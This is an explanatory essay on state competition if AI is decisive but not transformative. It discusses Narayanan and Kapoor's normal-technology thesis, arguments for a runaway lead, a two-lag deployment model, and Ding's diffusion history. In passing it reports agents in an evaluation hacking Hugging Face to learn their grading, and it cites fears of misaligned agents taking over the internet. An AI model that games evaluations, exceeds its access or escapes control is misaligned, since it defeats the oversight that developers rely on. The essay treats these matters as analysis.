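# Strategic Competition Between States If AI Is Decisive but Not Transformative

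## What it means for AI to be decisive but not transformative

The normal-but-decisive assumption is a premise for national strategy that combines two claims about artificial intelligence (AI). The first is that AI will remain a normal technology, meaning that it will be powerful in the way electricity and computers are, stay under human control, and have its effects over decades as people and institutions adopt it. The second is that states will still gain or lose relative power depending on how well they use it.

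The claims that AI is decisive and that it is not transformative are independent. Someone who thinks of AI as the new electricity may also expect every country to benefit at about the same rate, so that no state gains on another. Someone else may think AI will settle which country leads the century precisely because it will soon stop resembling any earlier technology. A strategist who accepts both claims disagrees with each of these people, and has to plan for high stakes that build up slowly.

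### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, but definitions differ. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines it as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) defines it as systems that can automate most of the tasks humans perform. A system could meet one definition but not the other, which helps to explain why many experts expect AGI within a decade while a few, as Rendall and colleagues note, maintain that it already exists.

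Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every domain. Some writers reserve the term for AI that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity.

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, but far faster. This definition is based on AI's effects, while the other two are based on its abilities. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, researchers quoted by Rendall and colleagues, think AI is likely to bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade if companies keep scaling it up without an agreement to slow down. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half gave at least even odds that technological development would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Progress that fast would leave people very little time to adapt.

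A general-purpose technology keeps improving, is used in most sectors, and needs complementary changes before it yields its benefits. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the standard examples. The complementary changes, such as new skills, reorganised work or amended laws, tend to take longer than the technology itself.

Adoption is when a single firm, agency or military unit takes a technology into regular use, while diffusion is the technology's spread through a whole economy, an army or the world. Di Benedetto's reference-work chapter *Diffusion of Innovation* suggests thinking of diffusion as the sum of the adoption process over an entire market. A single ministry can adopt AI in a year, but for AI to diffuse through a civil service, hundreds of offices have to do the same, many of them with less money and less interest.

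### The normal-technology thesis

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the thesis in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. The word "normal" can mislead, because they apply it even to electricity and the internet, which they also call transformative. They reject the fast kind of transformation that the term "transformative AI" describes, and the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

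Their central argument is that new methods, new products and the use of those products each advance at their own pace, and the effects on society come last. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, illustrates these stages with legal research. Building the next version of a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) is invention, turning that model into a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool widely is diffusion.

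Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, splits diffusion in two and pairs every stage with an example, a yardstick and some of the things that slow it down:

| Stage | Example | Yardstick | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention: methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers herding into the same approaches |
| Innovation: products and applications | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a tool improves people's work | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
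| Early adoption | Individuals who build simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

The yardstick column matters to strategists because a benchmark score measures only the first stage. Narayanan points out that an AI model can pass the bar exam, but lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions.

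Narayanan and Kapoor call AI normal technology as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and a prescription for treating AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic interventions. A reader may accept the description but doubt the prediction, or accept the prediction but want stricter rules than the prescription allows. A national strategy depends most on the prediction, because a government that spends twenty years building up the use of AI is assuming that AI will remain a normal technology for that long.

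*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), published in September 2025, tried to clear up confusion over the word "normal". Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have profound effects, many of them unpredictable, and concede that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title. They predict that the effects will be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", which is not a prediction that AI progress will stall. Some readers had warmed to the thesis after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them, and Narayanan and Kapoor told those readers that they had possibly misunderstood it.

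Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many of the limits on what AI can accomplish lie outside the AI. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the enormous costs of not modernising it, because of institutional obstacles that smarter software would not remove. They also do not expect AI that improves its own design to lead to superintelligence, because a better design would not remove the bottlenecks outside the system.

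The thesis is therefore compatible with very capable models and gains no support from weak ones. This makes it robust but hard to test by watching the most capable models, so the evidence has to come from how quickly AI comes into use. Narayanan and Kapoor do allow one exception on capability. In a footnote, they acknowledge that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement. They also think that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong wholesale. Planners should take that seriously, because correcting the error would take more than shifting a few dates.

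### Two senses of "decisive"

People who call AI decisive for the balance of power may mean either of two quite different things.

The stronger meaning is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival. Amadori and colleagues call the belief in such a lead the dominance doctrine. According to this doctrine, AI systems become able to do most or all AI research, which speeds up progress. The leader's systems are better at producing further progress, so its lead grows. The leader uses this lead to develop weapons and defences that no rival can match, such as missile defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence, or cyberweapons that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate. It can then neutralise its opponents with little loss to itself and stay on top indefinitely. On this view, small head starts matter enormously. Leopold Aschenbrenner,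 whose 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* is one of the doctrine's main texts, considers it plausible that a lead of months could be decisive.

If AI is a normal technology, better models do not quickly become fielded weapons, factories or forces, because procurement, production and training take time. Others doubt that AI would be decisive for reasons that do not depend on this thesis. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

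The weaker meaning is that AI tips a competition that lasts for decades, with no single moment of victory. One state's firms become somewhat more productive than another's, its tax base grows faster, its armed forces learn to do things that others cannot yet do, and after a generation the ranking has changed. An economy that grows just half a percentage point faster than its rival every year for thirty years ends up about 16 per cent larger, relative to that rival, than it started. That is enough to matter for an arms budget or an alliance, but far from enough to dictate terms. The laggard can also catch up, which the dominance doctrine rules out.

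The normal-but-decisive assumption involves only this weaker meaning. It fits most easily into what Amadori and colleagues call the replacement doctrine, a broad family of views on which AI takes over many human tasks without overturning the existing economic and geopolitical order or letting one actor prevail over all others. But the doctrine also includes views that go beyond the assumption, such as those on which machines replace human workers almost completely.

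### Who builds policy on the assumption, and who does not

Narayanan makes the clearest case for planning this way. In the World Bank slides, he advises governments to promote diffusion rather than innovation, and to invest in what becomes more valuable as automation increases: AI literacy, workforce training, digitisation and open data, and energy infrastructure. In *What Everyone's Getting Wrong About AI*, an episode of the podcast Capitalisn't, he called talk of a Manhattan Project for AGI "deeply misguided" because any benefits of AGI would arrive over decades of diffusion rather than all at once. Narayanan and Kapoor are not writing chiefly about rivalry between states, though. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose work they cite as an influence, connects slow diffusion to national advantage. Some officials also start from practical use. India's ambassador to the United States,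 Vinay Kwatra, told technology executives in September 2026 that AI would gain scale in India only if it delivered practical benefits, according to the Indian news agency IANS (2026). He said a small grocer would pay 300 rupees a month for it only in return for a useful outcome. His view is more about development than power, but a strategy built on it would look much like one that assumes AI is decisive but not transformative.

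Others, including some in high office, reject the assumption. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. However, *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that he was proposing the phrase as a new name for frontier AI, so it is unclear how much of the dominance doctrine he meant to endorse. Not everyone who plans around superintelligence wants to race for it. Rendall and colleagues think that a race would risk defeat by a rival, war, and the loss of human control over AI, and they judge that China does not yet appear bent on one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) uses game theory to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence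 serves each state's own interest once the perceived harm from losing control is great enough. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, for example, criticises the thesis directly, as does a 2026 LessWrong post, *ai is not normal technology*.

### Why the question is live in December 2026

The debate has moved well beyond specialists. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) framed the question as whether AI is normal. In October, Narayanan discussed what kind of technology AI is on The Ezra Klein Show, in the episode *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026).

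One reason is that the models have become very capable. Rendall and colleagues write that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, now play a crucial role in AI engineering, and that this is arguably an early stage of the self-reinforcing progress on which the dominance doctrine depends. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. After that incident, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) conceded in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had underestimated how quickly capabilities could improve in domains such as cybersecurity and had trusted companies too much to take basic precautions, but they maintained that many of their distinctive claims had held up.

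The other reason is that people disagree about how fast AI is being put to use. Those who think it is spreading at record speed cite ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users turned to one on any given day. Narayanan's slides report that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours, and estimate the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. These figures are more than a year old, and use may have grown a good deal since. The high end of each range is also seven times the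 low end, so optimists and sceptics can both find support in these estimates.

### What a planner has to answer

A planner who assumes that AI will be decisive but not transformative must first separate arguments for urgency that rest on national advantage, which would matter even if AGI never came, from those that rest on the arrival of AGI. The next step is to study how electricity and computing changed which economies led and which armed forces prevailed, because this history is the main evidence that a slow technology can shift the balance of power at all. The planner then needs to find out which economies are using AI, as opposed to merely having access to it, and whether armed forces are fighting or planning any better because of it. With at least rough answers, a government can decide which policies deserve more or less money, and which safety problems to address first when most of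 the danger comes from how people use AI. Since the assumption may be false, the planner also needs to know what evidence would count against it and what to prepare in case that evidence appears.

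## How to separate claims about advantage from claims about AGI

People who say that their country must win the AI race usually give one or two reasons and leave their listeners to supply the rest. The full argument has five premises:

1. A powerful new AI capability arrives.
2. One state has it first.
3. Rivals cannot soon copy it.
4. That state can quickly turn the capability into military or economic power.
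5. Rivals cannot offset that power by other means.

The conclusion that the leading state "wins" requires all five premises. If rivals copy the capability within months, the lead is too short to matter much, and if the leader's armed forces take ten years to absorb it, the lead may be gone before they can use it. If each premise has a 70 per cent chance of being true given the ones above it, the chance that all five are true is about 17 per cent.

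People who expect AGI soon would consider the later premises much more likely. They think an AI able to improve itself would pull ahead too fast for anyone to copy it, and would work out on its own how armies and firms should use it. People often rely on AGI to support these premises too, although it seems to belong only to the premise about what arrives.

We can therefore test an argument by taking AGI out of it. We replace the premise about what arrives with a modest one, that AI keeps improving and people keep finding uses for it, and then ask whether any of the speaker's reasons for the other four premises still hold. The part of the argument that is still supported is a claim about national advantage, which a government could act on even if AGI never came. The rest is only as strong as the evidence that AGI is coming.

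Taking AGI out usually leaves a smaller claim standing, because a state can gain ground in a long competition on much weaker premises than it would need to win outright:

| Premise | What winning outright requires | What gaining ground over decades requires |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | AGI or superintelligence | Steady improvement in the kind of AI that already exists |
| Being first | The best model at the critical moment | Earlier or wider use in the sectors that matter |
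| Copying | Rivals cannot catch up before the leader acts | Rivals need years to match the leader's skills, organisations and infrastructure |
| Conversion into power | Months | Years or decades |
| Offsetting | No countermeasure works, including nuclear weapons | Countermeasures are costly or incomplete |

According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, three ideas became popular together in Washington after the release of ChatGPT: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate permanently. Officials then chose to slow China down by restricting its access to chips. An official who no longer believes the first two ideas may still favour those restrictions, but needs a different reason for them.

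### Trump's speech to the United Nations

President Trump claimed in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world* (Innocent, 2026) quotes the surrounding sentences, in which he said that the United States was leading China and everyone else "by a lot" and was going to keep it that way. Reuters' *Trump at UN* (2026) adds that he refused to stifle the growth of something "bigger than the Industrial Revolution".

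These remarks cover the arrival of a capability and the claim that one state has it first. Trump treated keeping the lead as an aim, and gave no reason why China could not copy the capability. He also did not explain how a lead would turn into power. His comparison with the Industrial Revolution is about size, and it is awkward for his purpose because that revolution took generations and spread to Britain's rivals. He does not discuss in either account whether other countries could offset an American lead. Innocent's headline describes the winner as dominating the world, which goes further than anything Trump says in the article.

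If "super intelligence" is only Trump's new name for AI, this claim has no AGI premise to remove, and he was only telling the world that leading in AI is good for a country.

His administration had already made that case more carefully in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote the plan's opening, which predicts that whichever country has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. These predictions don't depend on AGI, so a planner can ask directly how large the benefits are and how long they would last. The plan also compares AI to the space race, but Arbel and Tokson object that AI has no finish line comparable to reaching the Moon.

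### Amodei's essay on pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. He wants companies to slow down so that safety work can keep up. They would first give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, then agree on limits with other companies in democracies. Finally, governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states.

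According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei thinks that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. He fears that if those projects pulled ahead, they could "militarily dominate democracies (for example with AI-driven drones)".

All five premises are present, at least by implication. The first two are that self-improving AI is arriving and that either side could end up ahead. The third is that the lead is hard to copy, since otherwise American companies would have no lead to give up for safety. The fourth is that drones turn AI capability into power, and the fifth, implied by "dominate", is that democracies would be unable to counter them.

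Without self-improving AI, states would just have drones with better software. A state that fielded them sooner would have an advantage, and Bauschard, who mostly disagrees with Amodei, accepts that the United States has to keep up with China on such weapons. But it no longer follows that the leading state would dominate the others. As Bauschard points out, however well a model scores on benchmarks, someone still has to source the minerals, build the factories, train the units and move the equipment.

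Bauschard asks which capability an AI lead is in, how large it is and how long it will last. "A Chinese lead in AI" could mean a better model, more robots in factories or more effective cyberattacks, and one country need not be ahead in all of them. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, spoke of two separate leads in April, when he praised one of Anthropic's models and also pointed to America's lead in computing power, according to The Star's *Bessent calls Anthropic’s Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* (2026).

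Bauschard also objects that Amodei contradicts himself by fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that it would obey the Chinese state. This objection applies even to someone who expects AGI, but it is not quite fair, because Amodei treats these as two separate dangers. He writes that the Chinese projects would risk losing control of AI, and that they could dominate democracies even if they kept control. Only the danger of domination is a claim about national advantage.

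### Horowitz and Kahn on the AGI delusion

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, argue in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (2025) that the United States should not distort its policy by racing to build AGI. Because definitions of AGI differ, they say, nobody can specify what would count as reaching it. They expect AI to advance step by step, as other general-purpose technologies have, and the competition with China to last perhaps a generation. They warn that the United States could keep building the world's best models and still fall behind countries that make better use of them.

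Horowitz and Kahn's claim about advantage passes the test automatically because they have already taken AGI out of it. But to prove the claim, they still have to show that a lead in using AI is hard to copy, and their historical examples give mixed support. Nicolaus Otto, a German, invented the modern combustion engine in 1876, but companies around the world made fortunes from cars. Nobody captured the global market for electricity either. These examples count against a lasting monopoly, but they also raise the question of why a lead in adoption should last any longer. The essay's best answer is the Ford Motor Company, which dominated the early car market through its innovations in production. Rivals can buy an engine or download a model, but learning to run a better factory takes them longer. Horowitz and Kahn offer little evidence that AI works the same way.

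Part of their essay is also out of date. They wrote after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, when they saw shallow reasoning and brittle generalisation in the best models and thought superintelligence unlikely to be imminent. Thirteen months later Amodei was describing AI that speeds up its own development. But their argument about adoption, like Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis, does not depend on weak models. They cite estimates that more than 80 per cent of AI projects fail to deliver results and that 88 per cent of pilots never reach production. Those figures come from 2025, and high failure rates are common when firms try something new. They therefore support the claim that adoption is slow, but don't show how slow.

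Colin Kahl's *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) describes more fully what remains of the competition without AGI. Kahl, a former Pentagon official, thinks it is splitting into separate contests over the best models, over data centres and chips, over whose technology and standards the rest of the world uses, and over putting AI into robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one does not automatically bring a lead in another. He expects a lopsided two-power world in which American firms lead in advanced AI services while Chinese firms gain ground by spreading cheaper models abroad and building AI into machines. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five races, including races to integrate AI into national security organisations and into the economy. The writer Dan Wang, whom the Lowy Institute quotes, prefers to talk about winning "the AI future"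 rather than a race. A planner can test the five premises against each of Kahl's contests separately, and will probably get different answers.

### The case for a lead that feeds itself

Neither Trump nor Amodei explains in detail why being first should lead to domination. The theory of decisive strategic advantage does, and its best-known version is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom models the speed at which an AI system improves as the skilled effort going into its design divided by how hard it is to improve. People supply the effort at first. Once the system can do most of the design work, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next, and progress speeds up unless the difficulty of improving it rises just as fast. The system might then go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or weeks, before a rival a few months behind had begun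 the same step.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, presents a similar idea in terms of labour. A company with one AI as good as its best researchers could run thousands of copies of it at many times human speed. If that made research ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year.

A short lead might then matter a great deal. Suppose an American company gets the tenfold speed-up eight months before any Chinese company. By the time its rival begins, the American company has made progress that would have taken eighty months, or nearly seven years, at the old pace. Slow diffusion does not refute this argument, because the research takes place inside the laboratory that built the AI, where adoption is quick.

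Arbel and Tokson doubt that growth would be so steep. Returns normally diminish as a technology develops, and each further step in AI performance has required a multiple of the computing power used for the previous one. They expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to become the bottlenecks, and they think rivals would soon catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. But a rival who follows the same growth curve eight months later is still eight months behind, which is a large gap in capability while the curve is steep. That gap narrows only when the curve flattens, so the important question is whether the leader can do something irreversible before then.

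Their evidence that rivals can copy AI is better. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked, but the release showed that the approach could succeed. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model of its own. Companies can also train a model on the outputs of a rival's model, which researchers call distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Arbel and Tokson admit that some leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories, capital and manufacturing know-how that nobody can learn from a research paper, so a lead in compute should outlast a lead in models.

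Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, disputes the idea that a lead in AI models turns directly into national power. He and Sebastian Elbaum have called the belief in a runaway lead the "singularity delusion". In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*, a podcast interview from June 2026, he describes what would slow the leading country down. Any institution that adopts AI has to settle its own internal politics, ask whether customers must agree to the use of their data, and find out who is liable when something goes wrong. The country also needs enough data centres and power stations to run the model across its whole economy. Believers in the runaway lead reply that a sufficiently intelligent model would work out how to get itself adopted by a company or an army. Mallaby disagrees because he expects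 people to insist on supervision and caution however intelligent the model is.

Rivals can also act against a lead directly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to sabotage any rival that makes a bid for dominance, for instance through cyberattacks on its data centres. They take superintelligence seriously, yet still expect the leader to face resistance. Arbel and Tokson point out that many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks, and so are hard to disable with cyberweapons. They conclude that the only lasting way to win would be to conquer the rival, destroy its ability to do AI research or threaten it with annihilation, and that officials who want this should say so openly. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* adds that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. Mallaby thinks a somewhat stronger China might make war with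 the United States less likely.

### A model with two lags

The disagreement over friction is easier to follow with a simple formula. Let A(t) be the capability of the best AI in existence at time t, measured in months. A state's own best models are l months behind that frontier. It then takes a further d months to get a model into regular use across its economy or its armed forces. The capability the state has in use is

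A(t − l − d).

The deployment lag d covers the whole of diffusion, not just a model's release.

A leader might be at the frontier but take 30 months to deploy new AI, while its follower is 8 months behind the frontier but takes only 18 months to deploy. The leader would then be using A(t − 30) and the follower A(t − 26), so the leader would be four months behind in deployed AI. In December 2026, the leader would be using the best AI of June 2024 and the follower the best of October 2024. OpenAI released o1 between those dates, so only the follower would be using reasoning models.

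The follower is ahead in use whenever it saves more time on deployment than it loses at the frontier. In the example, it saves twelve months and loses eight, which puts it four months ahead. The size of that advantage depends on how fast the frontier is moving. If capability doubles every year, the follower's AI in use is about 26 per cent better, and if capability doubles every four months, it is twice as good.

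The eight-month figure is Mallaby's estimate of China's lag in June 2026, and most other estimates are lower. The Asia Society puts the gap at two to three months, down from 12 to 14. In July, Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* judged the Chinese model Kimi K3 about equal to or somewhat better than Claude Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's flagship until the month before. Anthropic itself describes Chinese laboratories as "not far behind" on model intelligence. The most recent estimate, in Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), put the American research lead at a few months in October. These comparisons can understate the gap, though, if companies hold back their best models, as Anthropic did for a while with Mythos. Mallaby supposes, for the sake of argument, that the gap could grow to 12 or even 15 months.

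With the same invented deployment lags, the result changes like this:

| Follower's lag behind the frontier | Who is ahead in use |
|---|---|
| 3 months | Follower, by 9 months |
| 8 months | Follower, by 4 months |
| 12 months | Neither |
| 15 months | Leader, by 3 months |

No one has measured the deployment lags in the example, and the evidence that China's is shorter is weak. Horowitz and Kahn note that China is scaling up robots faster and that its AI Plus Initiative aims for widespread use in industry by 2027, but that is only a target. Mallaby was impressed by what he saw on a trip to China in March. AI cameras now inspect the undersides of the bullet trains between Beijing and Shanghai, and sensors measure river pollution well enough for downstream cities to pay upstream ones to keep the water clean. But companies choose what to show a visitor, and he did not make the same tour of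 American firms.

The formula shows that a leader should look for gains in deployment, because its lag behind the frontier cannot fall below zero. If the leader pushes the frontier forward and its rivals stay the same number of months behind, both sides end up with better AI and the order does not change. Cutting its deployment lag by a month improves the leader's position by a full month.

### Where the two-lag model fails

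The model uses a single deployment lag for each state, but deployment times vary widely by use. A hospital may need years to reorganize its work around a new AI system, while a cyber unit or an AI company's own researchers could use a new model within days. If both states need one month to deploy, the leader keeps its full eight-month lead. Mallaby considers Mythos capable of cyberattacks that would endanger the whole internet, including the financial system. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet. He is describing a loss of control, but in his scenario AI also needs little from factories or ministries to cause harm online. Friction gives the least protection where deployment is fast, and the normal-but-decisive assumption is weakest there.

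The lag behind the frontier may also not stay fixed, because AI now helps with AI research, and the country with more compute can run more AI researchers and more experiments. Parrack, a researcher at Forethought, estimates that America has about nine times as much compute as China. Kahl earlier put the American share of the world's total at roughly 70 per cent and the Chinese share at 10. Research does not speed up in proportion to compute, because researchers cannot run every experiment at once. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart would do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If that held for a year and nothing leaked, the leader would gain almost 11 months on its rival. Leaks could undo all of that gain, and Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China can steal the models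 or the methods behind them. He does not think the leading laboratories are on course to stop a determined state.

Compute also affects how much AI a state can use, which the formula leaves out. Parrack estimates that if American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could still run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces. A follower that was four months ahead in use might have better AI in its factories but far less of it. The smaller quantity would matter less in a country whose offices and factories had not yet found uses for the AI they already had, so the leader's compute matters most once friction has fallen.

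Finally, better AI might shorten the deployment lag, for example by rewriting old software or training staff, and this is where Mallaby and the believers in a runaway lead disagree most. Suppose it halves the lag in both countries, to 15 months for the leader and 9 for the follower, while the follower stays 8 months behind the frontier. The leader then uses A(t − 15) and the follower A(t − 17), so the leader has gone from behind to two months ahead without either country changing its policy. A strategy built on faster adoption therefore loses some of its value as AI gets easier to adopt, and planners who rely on it should measure deployment lags often enough to notice them falling.

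## What electricity and computing show about economic power

Governments that try to adopt AI faster than their rivals are betting that states gain power by using a technology widely, whoever invented it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the fullest historical case for that bet in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Princeton University Press, 2024). He studies how three industrial revolutions changed the ranking of the leading economies and argues that the states that came out ahead were better than their rivals at spreading new technology.

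### Leading sectors against diffusion

Ding argues against leading-sector theory, the standard account in international relations. It holds that a technological revolution creates a few fast-growing industries, and the state whose firms dominate them earns monopoly profits until rivals catch up. Those profits, and the know-how that spills over into other industries, make that state the leading economic power.

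Ding thinks the technologies that matter most are general-purpose ones, which do little for an economy until most of its industries have adopted them. Adoption takes decades and requires many people who understand the technology well enough to adapt it to a brewery or a railway. Ding gives most weight to the schools, universities and technical associations that train these people, which he calls a country's skill infrastructure.

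| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the gains come | Soon after the invention | Decades later |
| Source of the advantage | Monopoly profits in a few new industries | Use across most of the economy |
| Key people | Star scientists and pioneering firms | Large numbers of ordinary engineers |
| What governments should do | Fund breakthroughs and stop them leaking abroad | Widen technical education |

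Using a technology widely can matter more than monopolising a new industry. Suppose a new industry makes up 3 per cent of an economy and doubles its productivity. The whole economy gains about 3 per cent. If a technology instead makes 60 per cent of the economy 10 per cent more productive, the gain is about 6 per cent. A leading-sector theorist would answer that the new industry also earns profits abroad and that other industries learn its methods, so this arithmetic alone can't settle which matters more.

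### Britain, the United States and Japan

Both theories can explain why Britain, which produced the spinning jenny and James Watt's steam engine, led the world economy in the early nineteenth century. Ding therefore looks at where they disagree, such as how soon the gains came and how many industries shared in them. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024), a review of the book, British productivity and industrial output began to rise steeply only decades after the inventions in cotton spinning, which is later than leading-sector theory predicts. Ding attributes the rise to mechanisation and the factory system, which spread gradually through many trades and took Britain past France and the Netherlands.

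Britain also had unusually many mechanics who could build, install and repair ordinary machines. Mechanics' institutes held night lectures for them, and trade associations connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs. France had more famous engineering schools, such as the École Polytechnique, but these trained a small elite. Most of the institutes date from the 1820s or later, which is a difficulty for Ding because they explain the later part of Britain's rise better than its beginning.

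Leading-sector theorists often cite late nineteenth-century Germany, because its chemical firms came to make most of the world's synthetic dyes. Ding asks why the United States nevertheless pulled further ahead. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) summarise his answer in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a set of reviews in *Asia Policy* with a reply from Ding: Germany had the star scientists, but the Americans scaled up basic chemical processes across many industries. Most of his case concerns machine tools. American gunmakers used them to cut interchangeable parts, and makers of sewing machines, bicycles and cars later adopted the same methods. American colleges trained the large numbers of average mechanical engineers that these firms needed.

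Electricity therefore matters less to this case than its reputation suggests. The United States overtook Britain before the First World War, when most American factories still ran mainly on steam. Leading-sector theory does get some support from Germany, whose economy passed Britain's in total size, though not in output per head, shortly before the war.

Japan is the best case for Ding's argument because it did not become the leading economy as expected. In the 1980s, American policymakers feared that Japan's strength in consumer electronics and semiconductors would put it in the lead (Wellisz 2024, *Tomorrow's Electricity*). By 1988 Japanese firms were selling about half of the world's semiconductors, and leading-sector theory would have predicted that Japan would overtake the United States. Instead, Japan's catch-up in productivity stalled in the 1990s, while the gap in computer use between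 the two countries widened (Ding 2021, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, doctoral thesis). American banks, shops and offices used computers more widely and could draw on many more software engineers and computer scientists.

In *Research*, a summary of his publications, Ding adds the case of the Soviet Union in the early post-war years. Its inventions, including the first satellite put into orbit, made it look like a scientific superpower. Ding argues that its capacity to spread innovations was a better guide to its long-term growth.

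### Skills and computer use in other countries

These cases involve only great powers, so Ding also ran a statistical test on nineteen advanced and emerging economies from 1995 to 2020. For each, he estimated how many universities, relative to population, could train software engineers to a reasonable standard, and compared that with the share of households that had a computer. Countries with more such universities had higher rates of computer use, even after he adjusted for income. Further tests on larger groups of countries gave results in the same direction.

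The result supports the link between skills and diffusion, but it doesn't show that diffusion then changes the balance of power. The share of households with a computer is also a rough proxy for how firms use computers, which is what Ding's theory is about.

Skills are also only one of many factors associated with computer use. Around 2000, countries with more computers also tended to have higher incomes, more schooling, more telephone lines, more electricity and better regulation. India had fewer than six personal computers per thousand people, while more than six in ten Americans owned one. Yet India already had a large software industry working mostly for foreign customers. Its engineers did little to spread computers within India as long as few Indian firms could afford to hire them or had reliable power.

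Management may matter as much as engineering. In *Americans Do IT Better* (2012), Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen studied firms operating in Europe, where productivity growth had not sped up after 1995 as it had in the United States. American multinationals got more out of their computers than other multinationals did. European establishments also got more out of their computers after American firms bought them, but not after firms from elsewhere did. They attribute most of the difference to tougher practices in hiring, promoting and rewarding staff. All these firms could hire from the same European labour markets, so national differences in technical education cannot explain the gap.

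The broadest evidence that diffusion affects national income comes from Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), which covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. Comin and Hobijn estimate that differences in adoption account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per head between countries. They compare rich countries with poor ones, though, and adoption gaps between the leading powers are much smaller.

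### How factories learned to use electricity

The economic historian Paul David explained why such delays are so long in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Economists were then wondering why computers had not made workers more productive, and David replied that an observer in 1900 might have wondered the same about electricity. Two decades after Thomas Edison's light bulb, about 3 per cent of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power for factory machinery.

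In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a line shaft, a long shaft that ran beneath the ceiling. Leather belts drove the machines from the shaft. The whole system had to turn even if only one machine was working, and a single breakdown could stop a floor. Owners put the machines that needed the most power closest to the shaft, regardless of the order of the work, and they built factories several storeys high to keep the shafts short.

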